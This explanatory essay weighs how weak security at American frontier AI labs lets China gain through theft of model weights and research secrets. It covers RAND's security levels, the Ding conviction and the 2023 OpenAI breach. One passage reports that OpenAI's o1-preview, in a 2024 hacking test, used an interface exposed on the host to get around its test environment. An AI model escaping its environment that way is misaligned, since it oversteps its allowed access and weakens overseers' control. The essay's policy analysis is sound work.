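# Weak security at frontier AI labs as China's main channel of advantage

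## What is the argument, and what does it answer?

Most of the world's strongest AI models come from a few American companies, the frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. This American lead comes up in almost every argument about AI safety regulation, meaning laws that would require a lab to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety policy or report accidents to the government. Opponents of such laws raise the China objection, which is that limits on American development give the advantage to China. The security reply is that a lab that races ahead without protecting its models and research from spies also helps China, and may shrink the American lead more than any safety law would.

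### The objection at its strongest

In politics the objection is usually stated briefly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from politicians and companies. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations". Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it took off, and OpenAI described to the White House a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters defended with the same argument, but it never became law.

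A better version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants AI development to slow down. He wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their labs only by as much as they lead; beyond that point, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Any rule that slows these labs reduces their lead, because it doesn't slow Chinese labs. People who expect AI to become very powerful can't dismiss this, because the more powerful they expect it to be, the more it matters who has it first. But there is no agreement on how much of the lead can be given up. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

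Abiri breaks the objection into three premises: a head start lasts, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing takes away. The security reply is mainly an attack on the first premise.

Suppose a lab is seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals. A safety rule that delayed each release by a month would leave it six months ahead. If Chinese intelligence copied the newest model on the day training ended, the lead on that model would be close to zero, provided China had the chips to run it. China would then start to fall behind again, unless it could steal the next model too.

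### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. A lab spends months and a great deal of money on training. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating that work, and can get around any safeguards the lab added.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. They exist in researchers' heads as well as in code and internal documents, so a thief may be able to get them by hiring a researcher or getting one to talk, without breaking into anything.

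Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs access only to the answers, which paying customers have, so the weights never leave the lab.

Compute is the chips and running time that developers use to train and run models. Nobody can steal it over a network the way they can steal a file. It also limits the value of the other thefts, because stolen weights are useless until someone loads them onto many good chips. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

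### Who makes the reply, and to what end

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the reply its best-known wording in June 2024. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicted that on the current course the leading Chinese labs would be in San Francisco and London. He thought the urgent problem was the theft of methods, not weights, since a stolen GPT-4 would do little for Beijing without the methods behind it. Labs had stopped publishing them and were already inventing the techniques that much stronger systems would need. He expected the key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. His evidence of weak lab security was partly anecdotal, including talk at parties and screens that passers-by could read through office windows. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "own assumption" was that China received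 nightly downloads of all American AI research. Andreessen is a prominent opponent of AI regulation, so the premise has never been confined to one side of the AI policy debate.

Aschenbrenner wants America to race and to tighten security at its labs at the same time. He accepts that security slows research, but argues that working at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping a national edge is better than working at full speed and losing the whole edge to theft. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave some room to make the technology safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

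The argument about weak security has a gap when it is used to defend regulation. Theft may well hurt the US lead over China more than safety rules do, but that doesn't show that the rules do no harm. An opponent of regulation can accept the whole argument about theft and still conclude that the labs should harden their systems and Congress should otherwise leave them alone. To answer this, a defender of regulation has to show either that the rules do very little harm to the US lead or that they also improve security.

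In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, Scott Alexander estimated that the safety proposals then being discussed would add one or two per cent to the cost of training a model. He argued that some of them might help America on balance, because measures that stop a hostile AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also stop a Chinese spy from hacking his way in. His example is SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased model weights. This link between regulation and security is real but weak. On the wording Alexander quotes, the law requires a lab to describe its security, so a lab with poor security could comply by describing it. Alexander thinks China gains more from American chips than from theft. The chips reach China through smuggling and might soon be sold there openly.

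Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, defends regulation on different grounds. He argues that no lead in AI lasts, because companies release models openly, hackers breach the companies that don't, researchers change jobs, and falling costs let followers catch up. Giving up lasting safeguards for a few months' advantage is therefore a bad trade. This is a good argument for regulation, but it creates a problem for the security reply. If China would have caught up within months anyway, theft shortens America's lead by months at most.

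The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen takes the doubt further in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asking what a country would do with its lead if it reached human-level AI a year or two before its rival. The rival would then know that human-level AI is possible, and could "borrow/steal/imitate" its way there. Better security would deal with the stealing but not the borrowing or imitating, so the question is as hard for Aschenbrenner as for anyone who wants to race without tighter security.

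### How large is the lead?

Everything above depends on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, which people measure in different ways. The most systematic series comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese score so far and look up how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

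A later estimate by Epoch AI looks smaller. It found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) trailed the best closed ones by four months. The earlier figure compared China with America, but nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the two gaps have tracked each other closely. Epoch also used a generous rule to get four months. It resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

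The same data can also put the lag at about seven months instead of four, depending on how it is calculated. The open models were eight index points behind on average, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rise of eight points takes a little under seven months. So when the lead appears to shrink between two headlines, the difference may come only from the calculation.

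Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may still be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best models. In spring 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen, which partly guards against the tuning problem. CAISI placed V4 about eight months behind the leading American models and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June.

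Claims that the US has lost its AI lead use different measures. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking, and that an assumed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. But Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model in June. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent gap is between scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A percentage gap in test scores does not convert into months, and strong models tend to bunch near the top of a scale with a fixed maximum.

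By contrast, the newest estimate, given by Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* at the end of November 2026, is that the gap may be up to nine months. Ahmed names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs.

On this evidence, a fair estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is six to nine months, with four as the low end. This covers only released models. Chinese labs may be holding back strong systems, as the security specialist Alex Stamos suggested to Axios, and American labs certainly have unreleased models. A spy with access to a lab's servers could steal one of these American models, so theft might help China more than the public lead suggests. A short lead strengthens the China objection, because it leaves less time to spend on safety, but it also makes stealing a released model less valuable,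 because China was only months from building its equal.

### Five claims inside the reply

People usually make the security reply in one breath. It contains five claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Frontier labs cannot keep a capable state out. The research institute RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1, enough against amateurs, to SL5, enough against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, so this is a claim about where the labs stand on a known scale.
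2. What a state could take would close much of the lead. This depends on China's compute as much as on the stolen goods.
3. Racing keeps security weak. Labs under competitive pressure would have to be skimping on protection that they would otherwise buy.
4. The loss from theft is larger than the cost of safety regulation, in months of lead or some other common unit.
5. The loss from theft is also larger than what China gains through chips, distillation, open research and people who move.

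Rebutting the China objection doesn't require comparing weak security with chips and other channels. If smuggled chips help China more than stolen weights do, weak security is no longer the main channel, but it may still set America back more than a safety law would. The rebuttal is harder to make without the link between racing and weak security, because an opponent of regulation could then adopt Aschenbrenner's programme of developing AI at full speed under tight security. And if the labs turn out to be able to keep a capable state out, the rebuttal fails because there is no loss from theft to weigh against the effects of a safety law.

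## How well are frontier labs secured against a state attacker?

Specialists usually rate lab security on the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The evidence is thin and much of it is anonymous, but nearly all of it suggests that the best-protected labs can probably stop most criminals, and that no lab can count on stopping a capable intelligence service that targets it.

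### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 people to build the scale. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier labs, eight of them in security, and the others included government security officials, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, then worked out what a lab would need to stop each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of the measures it adds |
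|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
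| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage for weights, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The SL3 row groups insiders with criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although an insider has far less money and starts with access to the lab's systems. RAND does not account for insiders at SL2, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

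SL4 and SL5 are the security levels meant for state attackers, and which one a lab needs depends mostly on how much the state wants what the lab has. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year but reserve their largest operations for a handful of targets. So China could send an attacker that SL3 was not designed to stop without ranking the lab among its most important targets.

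Even RAND's highest security levels don't guarantee protection against a state attacker. RAND defines SL4 as security that can "likely thwart most" standard state operations, and SL5 as security that could plausibly be claimed to do the same against top-priority ones. In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5 because some of what it requires did not exist.

### What a state could do

RAND lists 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Fifteen are hacking in the usual sense: running unauthorised code on the lab's machines, stealing login details, or breaking or bypassing the system that controls access. Five go through the AI system itself, for instance by reconstructing a model from its answers. Three reach data or networks that are supposed to be inaccessible, for example by wiretapping or by picking up signals that hardware gives off. Seven are physical,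 ranging from handling a machine in person to a military takeover of the building. Three go through suppliers. The last five go through people, and include bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

RAND listed an attack method only if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

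The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Eight methods got the lowest score for every class up to criminal syndicates but a higher one for states. A lab that had prepared only for criminals would have no reason to defend against these eight, and its security team might not have thought of them.

The experts scored an attack on an average technology company with SL1 security, and most frontier labs are probably better protected than that. They also counted an attack as successful if it got the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, even when several more steps remained. For both reasons, the scores are probably higher than the odds of stealing a frontier model in one operation. But a state can keep trying, which raises its overall chance of success.

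Experts also disagree about how much protection would stop a state. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and on what weak attackers can do. But some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a lab at SL3 is much safer than the scale implies.

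RAND gives several reasons why its estimates may understate the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the large state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public attacks will miss most of the serious ones. A state can also reuse the tools it develops against many targets, so the next attack takes far fewer resources than the first. And attackers this capable usually have methods that defenders learn about only years later.

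A lab has to close every route to its model weights, because an attacker needs only one that works. Even a lab with excellent network security can lose its weights if an old copy sits on a badly protected server or an employee takes a bribe. This is why RAND's benchmarks contain so many mundane items, such as rules on visitors, printed paper and software updates.

### Where the labs are on the scale

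No lab publishes its security level. Thiergart (2025) gave the most specific public estimate in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that some of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. She said others were much lower.

Thiergart presented this as her own estimate of something that is "not publicly stated anywhere". She is well placed to guess, because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. That role also gives her a reason to emphasize how far labs still have to go. The estimate dates from May 2025, and labs may have improved since then.

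Thiergart's estimate may even be generous. She said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to phase this out. RAND's benchmark for SL2 requires weights to be stored only on servers, so a lab with a copy on someone's laptop would fail a basic SL2 requirement regardless of its other security measures.

The more recent *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up from July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels. These are roughly the first two levels, which consist of good ordinary practice. This fits Thiergart's estimate, but the wording is too tentative to count as confirmation.

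The labs' own safety policies are a different kind of evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its protection. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI a Preparedness Framework that December. Both require stronger safety measures for models with more dangerous capabilities. RAND examined such policies in 2024 and found that none had yet turned its security commitments into concrete plans.

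Anthropic later specified that its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, as it stood in 2025, covered state hacking programmes only when they were untargeted, meaning that they attacked widely and did not single out Anthropic. A Chinese operation to steal Anthropic's best model would be targeted almost by definition, so the standard did not cover one. Its scope is close to RAND's SL3, the level at which Thiergart placed the stronger labs. At least for Anthropic, the standard is better evidence than any outsider's opinion for the claim that frontier labs cannot keep a capable state out. However, a lab's security may be better or worse in practice than its written standard.

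If the stronger labs are at SL3, they are one level below what RAND thinks is needed against a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, and two levels below what is needed against a top-priority one. That supports the first claim in the security reply, but it doesn't show that any such operation has taken place or succeeded.

### Research secrets are harder to guard

The levels in the table are for weights, which are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a lab can keep them on a few machines and watch for large amounts of data leaving. It can also let staff use a model without being able to copy it. These measures don't work for algorithmic secrets, some of which would fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

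Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a second set of five levels for these secrets, matched to the same five classes of attacker. They drew on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time. They list 44 methods of attack, most of them carried over from the work on weights. The six new methods have less to do with computers and include coaxing an employee into talking, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

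Most worryingly, some of these attacks take little skill. The experts rated recruiting or tricking people, and exploiting other failures of staff and procedure, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to top-priority state operations. Employees may also give secrets away by accident in conference talks and casual conversation. So Aschenbrenner's anecdotes about parties and office windows prove little by themselves, but they describe routes that specialists take seriously.

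To protect a research secret to a given level, a lab must first protect the related weights to a suitable level, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. It must then add further measures. A lab that has reached SL3 for its weights may therefore be well below the matching level for its research. There is no public estimate of labs' security levels for research, but it would be surprising if they were higher than their levels for weights.

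### The claim that China is already inside

The boldest public claim about lab security is that all the American frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had sources or access inside them. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, made this claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). If they are right, the labs have already failed to keep a state out.

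They spent a year studying how the United States might set up a secure national project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything). They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, people who had run state hacking operations, and researchers and executives at top labs. They argued for major government involvement and treated the race with China as already under way. Their findings could still be correct, but they didn't come from a neutral audit.

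The evidence that the labs have been penetrated is much weaker than the claim. The opening summary presents the claim as fact for all the labs, but its main support, given later, is the assessment of one unnamed former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. A former executive at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also spoke of how compromised one lab "might be", but the lab's name is redacted. Neither statement includes a date, a method or an example of a stolen file.

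Harris and Harris also reported a more serious allegation from an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024. Lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke from inside his lab that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. The joke is evidence of what some employees believed, but not that they were right. The insiders' allegation doesn't specify which models were stolen or by whom.

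A lab might be called "penetrated" because China has one junior informant there, or because it has standing access to the servers that hold the weights. A large company could easily have the first problem without the second. Harris and Harris go further and advise the government to assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret of every American lab and has passed them to its own companies. That assumption is sensibly cautious for planning a secret weapons project, but it is a guess about what has actually happened. Harris and Harris say they have no specific information on which Chinese companies received anything.

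Some of their argument rests on who works at the labs. A senior researcher told them that well over half of his colleagues were born abroad and that a large share were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers described how Beijing pressures people through relatives in China. These accounts explain how China might recruit a source, but they aren't evidence that any particular employee is one, and a lab that treated them as evidence would wrong many people.

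Their most concrete allegation about theft comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who said he knew of two serious flaws at the company. The first gave users far more access than they should have had, including to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model. The second, which security testers had found and recorded, would in his opinion have let any employee copy weights from the company's servers unnoticed. He said both flaws went unfixed for months after people reported them to management, and he didn't know whether OpenAI ever fixed them. If he is right, OpenAI did not then meet even SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. But he is one anonymous source, and readers have no account from OpenAI to compare with his.

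### Inside the data centres

In November 2024 Harris and Harris visited a data centre with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The building housed AI chips for a very large cloud company. The team found that security was uneven. Visitors would have had trouble photographing the computer halls, but other weaknesses had been left unprotected. One operator described a way to disable the site, worth more than $2 billion, for $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris left out the method, but wrote that cheap additions to the building would block the simplest version of the attack.

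This is the best-documented part of their work, since they visited the site and questioned the person responsible for it. It concerns sabotage, though, which wouldn't give the attacker a model but could still shorten the United States' lead by months. RAND's levels cover only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so a lab could reach a high level and still be easy to put out of action.

Other findings have more to do with theft. Many parts in American data centres come from China, and a supplier can tamper with a part before it arrives. Harris and Harris single out the small controllers that supervise servers and keep running when the servers are switched off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the chips for these controllers, which would make it an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. Harris and Harris offer no evidence that anyone has tampered with those chips. A former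 state hacker told them that current computing clusters were "not even close to being close" to SL5.

Harris and Harris also object to RAND's sharp division between criminals and states. Intelligence officials told them that states often train or support criminal groups, which may then use methods most analysts associate with governments. If this is common, the SL3 measures may fail against some of the attackers they are meant to stop.

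Thiergart, Harris and Harris, and RAND all conclude that frontier labs could not hold off a determined state. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three draw on a fairly small circle of security specialists and lab employees. Thiergart's group also takes its name from RAND's scale, which Harris and Harris use too. The same conclusion from an auditor with no stake in the debate would be stronger evidence.

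### Leaks that are public

Some security failures are undisputed, and few of them required a state's resources. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A developer can't recover a weight file once copies are circulating online.

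In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak is only weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights or training methods, which are much more sensitive than the code of a product that runs on customers' computers. But it shows that a company that talks a great deal about security can still publish something by mistake, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list code as one of the places where research secrets are kept.

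Labs have also had trouble keeping their own AI agents inside test environments, in 2026 and earlier. Harris and Harris describe a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's o1-preview found an interface that the testers had left exposed on the host machine and used it to get around a fault in the test. A spy with access to the test environment could have found the same interface.

These cases give some idea of how often labs make ordinary mistakes, which a state attacker would look for before using rare and expensive methods. They don't show how a lab would fare against a patient state attacker.

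### Wouldn't the labs protect something so valuable?

A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that all this underrates the labs. Their models are worth billions of dollars, and companies usually protect assets that valuable. The labs can afford good security staff and know that other companies would like to copy them. Harris and Harris, who are critical of the labs, accept that most had improved their security somewhat since early 2024. If Thiergart is right, the stronger labs now put serious effort into defending against insiders and organised crime, so a thief could no longer rely on luck alone and would have to plan.

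A lab has less at stake in its security than the country does. After a theft, it would still have its model and most of its customers. It might face a new competitor, but much of the loss to national security would fall on other people. A company that spent only what its own losses justified would therefore spend too little from the US government's point of view. RAND similarly argues that companies can reasonably set their own standards as long as they are mainly responsible for their own money, but that this becomes a problem once their security matters to everyone else.

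Attacking is also cheap compared with training a frontier model. RAND estimates that a standard state operation costs up to $10 million, and cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, released in 2023. A state could find the attempt worthwhile even if it valued the model at far less than its full worth and expected to fail several times.

Attackers have also breached companies whose whole business is security. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a media program on an employee's home computer. The employee had not installed a fix that had been available for more than two years. Attackers also put spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, which makes antivirus software. RAND's list of victims that had invested heavily in security also includes several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. Some of these organisations had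 budgets and legal powers that no AI lab has.

A lab may also misjudge the danger because it lacks information. According to Harris and Harris, American intelligence was not regularly briefing labs on the threats they faced, so their security teams were choosing defences without knowing what China could do. One former OpenAI researcher told them his guess was that the company knew the risk and didn't care, because the government would never punish it severely. But the sceptic's argument fails even for a lab that cares a great deal about security, since it can't simply buy a product that provides SL5 protection.

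The value of the models explains why labs have strengthened their security, but it gives much less reason to think that security is strong enough to stop a state.

### What an outsider can know

Outsiders can read the labs' policies, which state what a company intends to do, and the accounts of weight security that SB 53 requires. They can also listen to specialists who deal with the labs, like Thiergart, and count public breaches. Even that count is unreliable. Harris and Harris, for example, cite a break-in at OpenAI that the public learned about only a year later.

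No frontier lab publishes an independent test of its defences against a state-level attacker, though RAND's benchmarks already include parts of such a test. Under those benchmarks, a lab at SL3 or above should pay an elite outside team to attack it, with plenty of money, access to its designs and code, and permission to play a dishonest employee. From SL4, the team should include people who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and it should try to steal the model weights. Labs may well run exercises of this kind in private.

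Labs have good reasons to keep the details private, since a list of weaknesses would help the next attacker. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they can't responsibly share. But a lab could still name the security level it had reached and the firm that had checked, without revealing how the testers got in or where they failed. Until one does, outsiders have to judge labs' security from promises and rumours.

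Labs may also not know that they have been breached. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by the most capable attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a lab could honestly report no theft by China and be wrong. For the same reason, nobody outside government can refute the claim that every lab is penetrated, but a lack of reported thefts should not make that claim more credible.

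## What has China been shown to have taken from American AI companies?

Few cases of Chinese theft from American AI companies are public. The best documented is that of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied Google's designs for AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, meaning theft for the benefit of a foreign state, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of an American frontier model.

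Many claims go further than this on weaker evidence. The table orders the main ones from a court's findings down to a guess.

| Case or claim | Material | Evidence | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Designs for chips, servers and data-centre software | Convictions for theft | Not proven |
| Distillation by Chinese developers | Models' answers, not weights | Accusations by the White House, a House committee, OpenAI and Anthropic | Alleged |
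| Break-in at OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | Press reports based on unnamed sources | None suspected |
| Regular theft of leading models before early 2024 | Weights | Unnamed lab insiders, speaking to Harris and Harris | Alleged, but no state named |
| Nightly downloads from American labs | All AI research | An assumption by Marc Andreessen | Assumed |

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

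Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He helped make the chips in them run efficiently, so he had legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading Google's files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google had a system that logged certain transfers out of its network, but using Notes this way helped him avoid immediate detection.

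The files described the machines on which Google trains and runs its Gemini models. Some covered the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, including their instruction sets and the connections between them. Others covered the servers that hold the chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The seven categories of trade secrets in the charges did not include the weights of Gemini or any other model. Someone with these designs might save years of engineering, but would still have to get the chips made, build the data centre and train a model in it.

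Reports of how much he took differ because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the government's total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated only 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Those 105 are presumably the "more than two thousand pages" the Justice Department mentioned after the trial.

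A Chinese company was trying to recruit Ding at about the time the copying began. In emails from 13 June 2022 onwards, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on software to speed up AI training, discussed making him chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

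Ding openly used his Google experience to attract investors. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at a conference in Beijing, and a few days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "We just need to replicate and upgrade it." He also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's technology, Bloomberg Government reported. Prosecutors said the stolen documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process".

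Google first detected Ding uploading files on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Three days later Google learned about his presentation in Beijing, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

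The main theft went undiscovered for 19 months, even though Google had far more security staff than most labs could afford. It had guards, door badges, two-factor logins and automatic limits on network access for employees travelling to China, but these were of little use against an insider who was entitled to read the files and copied them slowly. Ding's lawyers argued that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google had therefore failed to keep them secret. Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to people who needed them for their work. The jury convicted Ding, so it must have accepted that the documents were trade secrets. But if the defence's figure is even partly accurate, a very large number of people could have done what he did.

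### Why the espionage convictions fell

American law punishes economic espionage more heavily than ordinary theft of trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or something it controls, or knew that the theft would do so. Prosecutors charged Ding only with theft in March 2024, then added the espionage charges in February 2025.

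The evidence of a state link came mostly from late 2023. Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. He also applied to a state-sponsored "talent programme" in Shanghai and promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Such programmes pay people to bring research and skills to China. An internal Zhisuan memo named government agencies and universities as possible customers. The U.S. Department of Justice added in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding meant to help two state-controlled bodies with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. On 29 January 2026 the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of espionage, after three hours of deliberation. The department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

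On 20 August, less than seven months after the conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). At trial, prosecutors had placed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023. Chhabria's main reason was that he did not think Ding's plans in the autumn of 2023 could prove what he had intended in the spring. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the documents to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already seeking state support. The judge objected that they had never presented this download to the jury as a theft, Courthouse News reported.

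Chhabria's doubts went beyond the timing problem. According to World Journal's *竊AI機密 前谷歌華人工程師丁林偉求刑5年 間諜罪因證據不足推翻*, he said that no evidence at trial had connected Ding's colleagues in China with the government or shown that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By the end of 2023, Ding clearly hoped for state money and state customers. Many Chinese start-ups presumably hope for the same, and that is very different from working for Chinese intelligence.

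It is also unclear whether China gained anything. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors did not have to prove otherwise to win the theft convictions, because copying trade secrets with the intention of profiting from them is a crime. Zhisuan no longer exists, according to a defence memorandum quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding may have passed on a good deal in conversation, and no court could take away the knowledge he had gained from years of experience. But his case, the only one that has ended in a conviction, is clearer evidence of a loss to Google than of a benefit to China.

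On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google about $189,000. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The amount of his fine is uncertain. Mint reports $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

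At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Less than two weeks earlier, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he had found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The earlier description is more worrying for lab security, because if a feeble thief can go unnoticed for 19 months, a trained one with government backing could probably do better.

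### The break-in at OpenAI

The best-known hacking case has no known connection with China. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the incident. OpenAI's executives told their staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker had no suspected ties to a foreign government.

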